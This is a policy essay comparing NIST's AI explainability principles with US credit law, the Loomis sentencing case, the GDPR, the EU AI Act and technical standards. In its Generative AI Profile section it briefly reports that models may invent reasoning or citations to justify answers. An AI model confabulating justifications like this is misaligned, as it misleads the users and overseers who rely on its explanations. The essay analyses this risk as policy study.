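In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) compared policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK. They argue that the framework narrowed NIST's earlier idea of explainability to the evaluation stage, because explanation appears as an outcome only under Measure 2.9, which says that organisations should explain, validate and document their models. They also criticise the framework for describing no explanation methods and setting no specific requirements for different users. Their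 criticism is fair for explanations, but documenting a system's limits belongs to "map", which comes before evaluation, so the narrowing didn't affect all four principles equally.

The chapter also assumes, questionably, that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of a system's output. A clear explanation can give people good reason to worry more. In the pneumonia study, the danger to asthmatics was real whether or not anyone perceived it, and the doctors discovered it because they understood a rule.

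NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024), usually known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Under Measure 2.9, it suggests explaining such a system by methods such as altering the prompt, deleting parts of the input, using gradients to score how much each part of the input affects the output, and building a smaller stand-in model. Developers should document the results, but the Profile sets no standard for checking them. Elsewhere, it warns that a model may invent reasoning or citations that seem to justify its answer, and that these can lead people to trust it too much. The Explanation Accuracy principle addresses this problem, although the Profile classes it as a kind of "confabulation", its word for hallucination.

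### NIST's work in late 2026

The framework is still in its first version, but NIST is revising it, according to the agency's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Explainability was not on that list, so the revised framework may well keep it.

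NIST's own research on the subject has a lower profile than it did in 2021. The explainability team's page, NIST's *AI Research* (2020), now carries a notice that the agency no longer updates it. The team had hoped to produce a "metrologist's guide to AI systems" that would sort out the field's tangled terminology. In a presentation from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave four AI priorities for the laboratory behind the principles:

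- changing how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems
- providing resources that help others make informed decisions about using AI
- making the US dominant in technical standards for AI
- enabling innovative uses of AI in high-priority areas

None of these names explainability, though measuring trustworthiness could include it. Nor does an archived web page mean that NIST has withdrawn the principles.

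NIST's recent AI guidance covers other subjects. In April 2026, the agency released a concept note for a new profile of the framework covering AI in critical infrastructure. NIST's main AI page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed both the framework and the concept note after an update on September 30, 2026.

### Who has used NIST's approach?

A voluntary document can gain legal weight if a law refers to it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, refers to the Generative AI Profile. A company accused of breaking the Act has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complied with the Profile or another recognised framework. This gives Texas companies a reason to follow the Profile but doesn't require them to.

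One detailed adaptation comes from Canada, where companies face different rules in different provinces. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, combines NIST's framework with federal and provincial requirements so that an organisation can do one assessment instead of several. The resulting scheme keeps all seven characteristics, including "explainable and interpretable", and adds a catalogue of controls, which grew from 31 in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026. Etemad illustrates it with invented scenarios involving visa applications, hospital scans and hiring. Because the scenarios are invented and Etemad works for the company that developed the scheme, the paper shows how NIST's approach could fit into another legal system, but not that it improved anyone's explanations.

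### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, gives a rejected applicant the right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. It must either state its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low.

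Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring model must name factors the model actually scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason. It must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness. But it needn't say how a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The regulation therefore requires accurate reasons, as the Explanation Accuracy principle does, but sets a lower standard than the Meaningful principle.

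The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons but doesn't require either. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for people who only just passed, and the other the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender's points table has a pass mark of 80 and an applicant scores 60.

| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
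|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Years in job | 10 | 12 | 14 |

She lost the most points on payment history when compared with people who just passed, and on income when compared with everyone, with a gap of 15 points in each case. Both reasons are true. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so if a model uses dozens of factors, the choice of method can determine which ones she hears about.

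A deep network has no points table to read the shortfalls from. A lender could use SHAP values instead, since they also measure distance from an average, but it would have to show that they reflect the actual reasons for the model's output. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with some models. In a 2023 circular, the Bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if it wasn't the real one.

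Such circulars interpret the law without adding to it, and a new administration can easily drop them. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Lenders have to give specific reasons with or without such guidance, because the Act and the regulation require it.

Newer guidance for banks is mostly about managing risk. In autumn 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners that covers uses of AI including credit decisions. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. It has sixteen components, such as data governance, testing, and documentation and auditability, but none is named after explainability. The OCC suggests that a bank's controls should depend on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated the technology is, so a simple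 program that can move money may need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. For models that are neither generative nor able to act on their own, which would include most credit-scoring models, the OCC refers examiners to a separate bulletin on model risk.

### The dispute over the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Phillips and colleagues cite a different US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as a source of the duty to give reasons. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Data Innovation said that the Act doesn't require credit reporting agencies, which collect data on borrowers, to share the reasons for their decisions. It asked NIST to remove the reference, but NIST kept it.

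The Center was right that the Act doesn't make an agency explain a refusal. Usually the agency hasn't made the decision. If a bank rejects someone because of a credit report, the bank's notice must say that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons. But the Center overlooked the Act's rules on credit scores. A lender that relied on a score must disclose it and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four.

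An applicant might therefore learn that her score was 610 and that late payments and high card balances had lowered it. This explains an output in NIST's sense, but the output is the score, not the refusal. NIST could have avoided the dispute by citing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers the refusal.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

Credit law is unusually demanding. In criminal sentencing, where much more is at stake, a US court accepted a score whose workings were secret.

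In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial system that Rudin criticises, and they rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. COMPAS's maker treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it had weighed the facts about him. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

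The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that COMPAS relied on his answers to a questionnaire and on public records, so he could check the facts that went into it even though he couldn't see how it combined them. It also noted that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and had said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017.

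The Wisconsin court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report containing the scores must also warn the judge that:

- the method is secret, so nobody can disclose how it weighs each factor
- the scores describe groups of similar offenders and can't identify which individuals will reoffend
- nobody had validated the system on Wisconsin's population
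- some studies suggest that it may rate minority offenders as high-risk too often

Checking the inputs would not have revealed a problem like the asthma rule, which was dangerous even when the patient's data was correct. The warnings are closer to the Knowledge Limits principle, but they come from the court, and they describe the system's limits without enforcing them. A judge who has read all four warnings still sees "high risk" and has to decide how to use it.

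### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. People affected by such a decision are entitled to ask for human review, challenge the result, and receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The regulation's preamble supports that reading more than its articles do. Nannini and colleagues thought in 2023 that the wording was too vague about what counts as a sufficient explanation, and risked offering only the illusion of a remedy.

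The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit too weak. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. It might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far the result would have changed with different data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

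Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see, a procedure that didn't exist in the Loomis case. This procedure resembles the US Chamber of Commerce's suggestion that companies disclose sensitive details to a few experts, except that the company doesn't choose who reviews them.

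The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (Pi, 2023) uses the wording of the 2021 proposal, which calls these organisations "users", a term that could suggest members of the public. The final Act calls them "deployers". Deployers must receive instructions that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it might cause harm. These instructions come closer to NIST's Knowledge Limits principle than anything in credit law does.

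Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision harms them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right can apply even if a human made the final decision. The right was not in the November 2022 draft, which Nannini and colleagues criticised for favouring oversight over explanations for the public. The European Parliament added it in later amendments.

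The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, gave developers more time to comply with Article 13. It postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which had been due that August, and Etemad notes that they now begin in December 2027. The National Law Review's summary gives the date as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it may not take effect on the same date. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter, so the right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

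### Technical standards

A law such as Article 13 doesn't specify how to make a network interpretable. Technical standards might, and in the EU they can have some legal force. If the European Commission accepts a standard for the purposes of the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the law. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European standards bodies can write their own standards for this purpose or adopt international ones.

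The main international work comes from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its 2020 report on trustworthy AI treats explainability as a way to reduce a system's vulnerabilities and surveys existing methods. A 2025 document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, describes approaches to explainability for different groups, including developers, policymakers and end users. Like NIST's principles, it is guidance, and companies can choose how much of it to adopt.

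Organisations can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how they manage AI. It requires them to have policies, assess risks and keep improving, but Etemad finds that it gives only limited guidance on technical controls. A bank could therefore hold the certificate and still send inaccurate letters. In 2023, the engineering association IEEE was working on a list of requirements that a system would have to meet before anyone could call it explainable.

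### The duties compared with the principles

| Duty | Must someone give a reason? | Must it be intelligible? | Must it be true? | Must someone state the system's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Yes, for each refusal, though sometimes only on request | Partly: it must be specific, but needn't say how a factor counted | Yes | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes, for a credit score | Partly: a list of factors is enough | Yes | No |
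| *Loomis* | No | No | No | Yes, to the judge |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Only information that helps the deployer interpret outputs | Yes, to the deployer | Yes, the instructions must be correct | Yes, to the deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | Yes | Not stated, but a false explanation would hardly be "meaningful" | No |

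The GDPR comes closest to NIST's first three principles. None of these duties gives the loan applicant a right to know that a model was used outside its limits to assess her. She might be self-employed, for example, while nearly everyone in the training data had a salary. The bank could then give her an accurate, clear reason for a score that the model should not have produced.

The laws can also be enforced, unlike the principles. If a US bank gave an applicant a false reason for refusing her credit, it would fail the Explanation Accuracy principle, but it could be sued or penalized only for breaking Regulation B. She wouldn't be able to tell from the refusal letter that the reason was false, so enforcement depends on an examiner or a court that can test the model.
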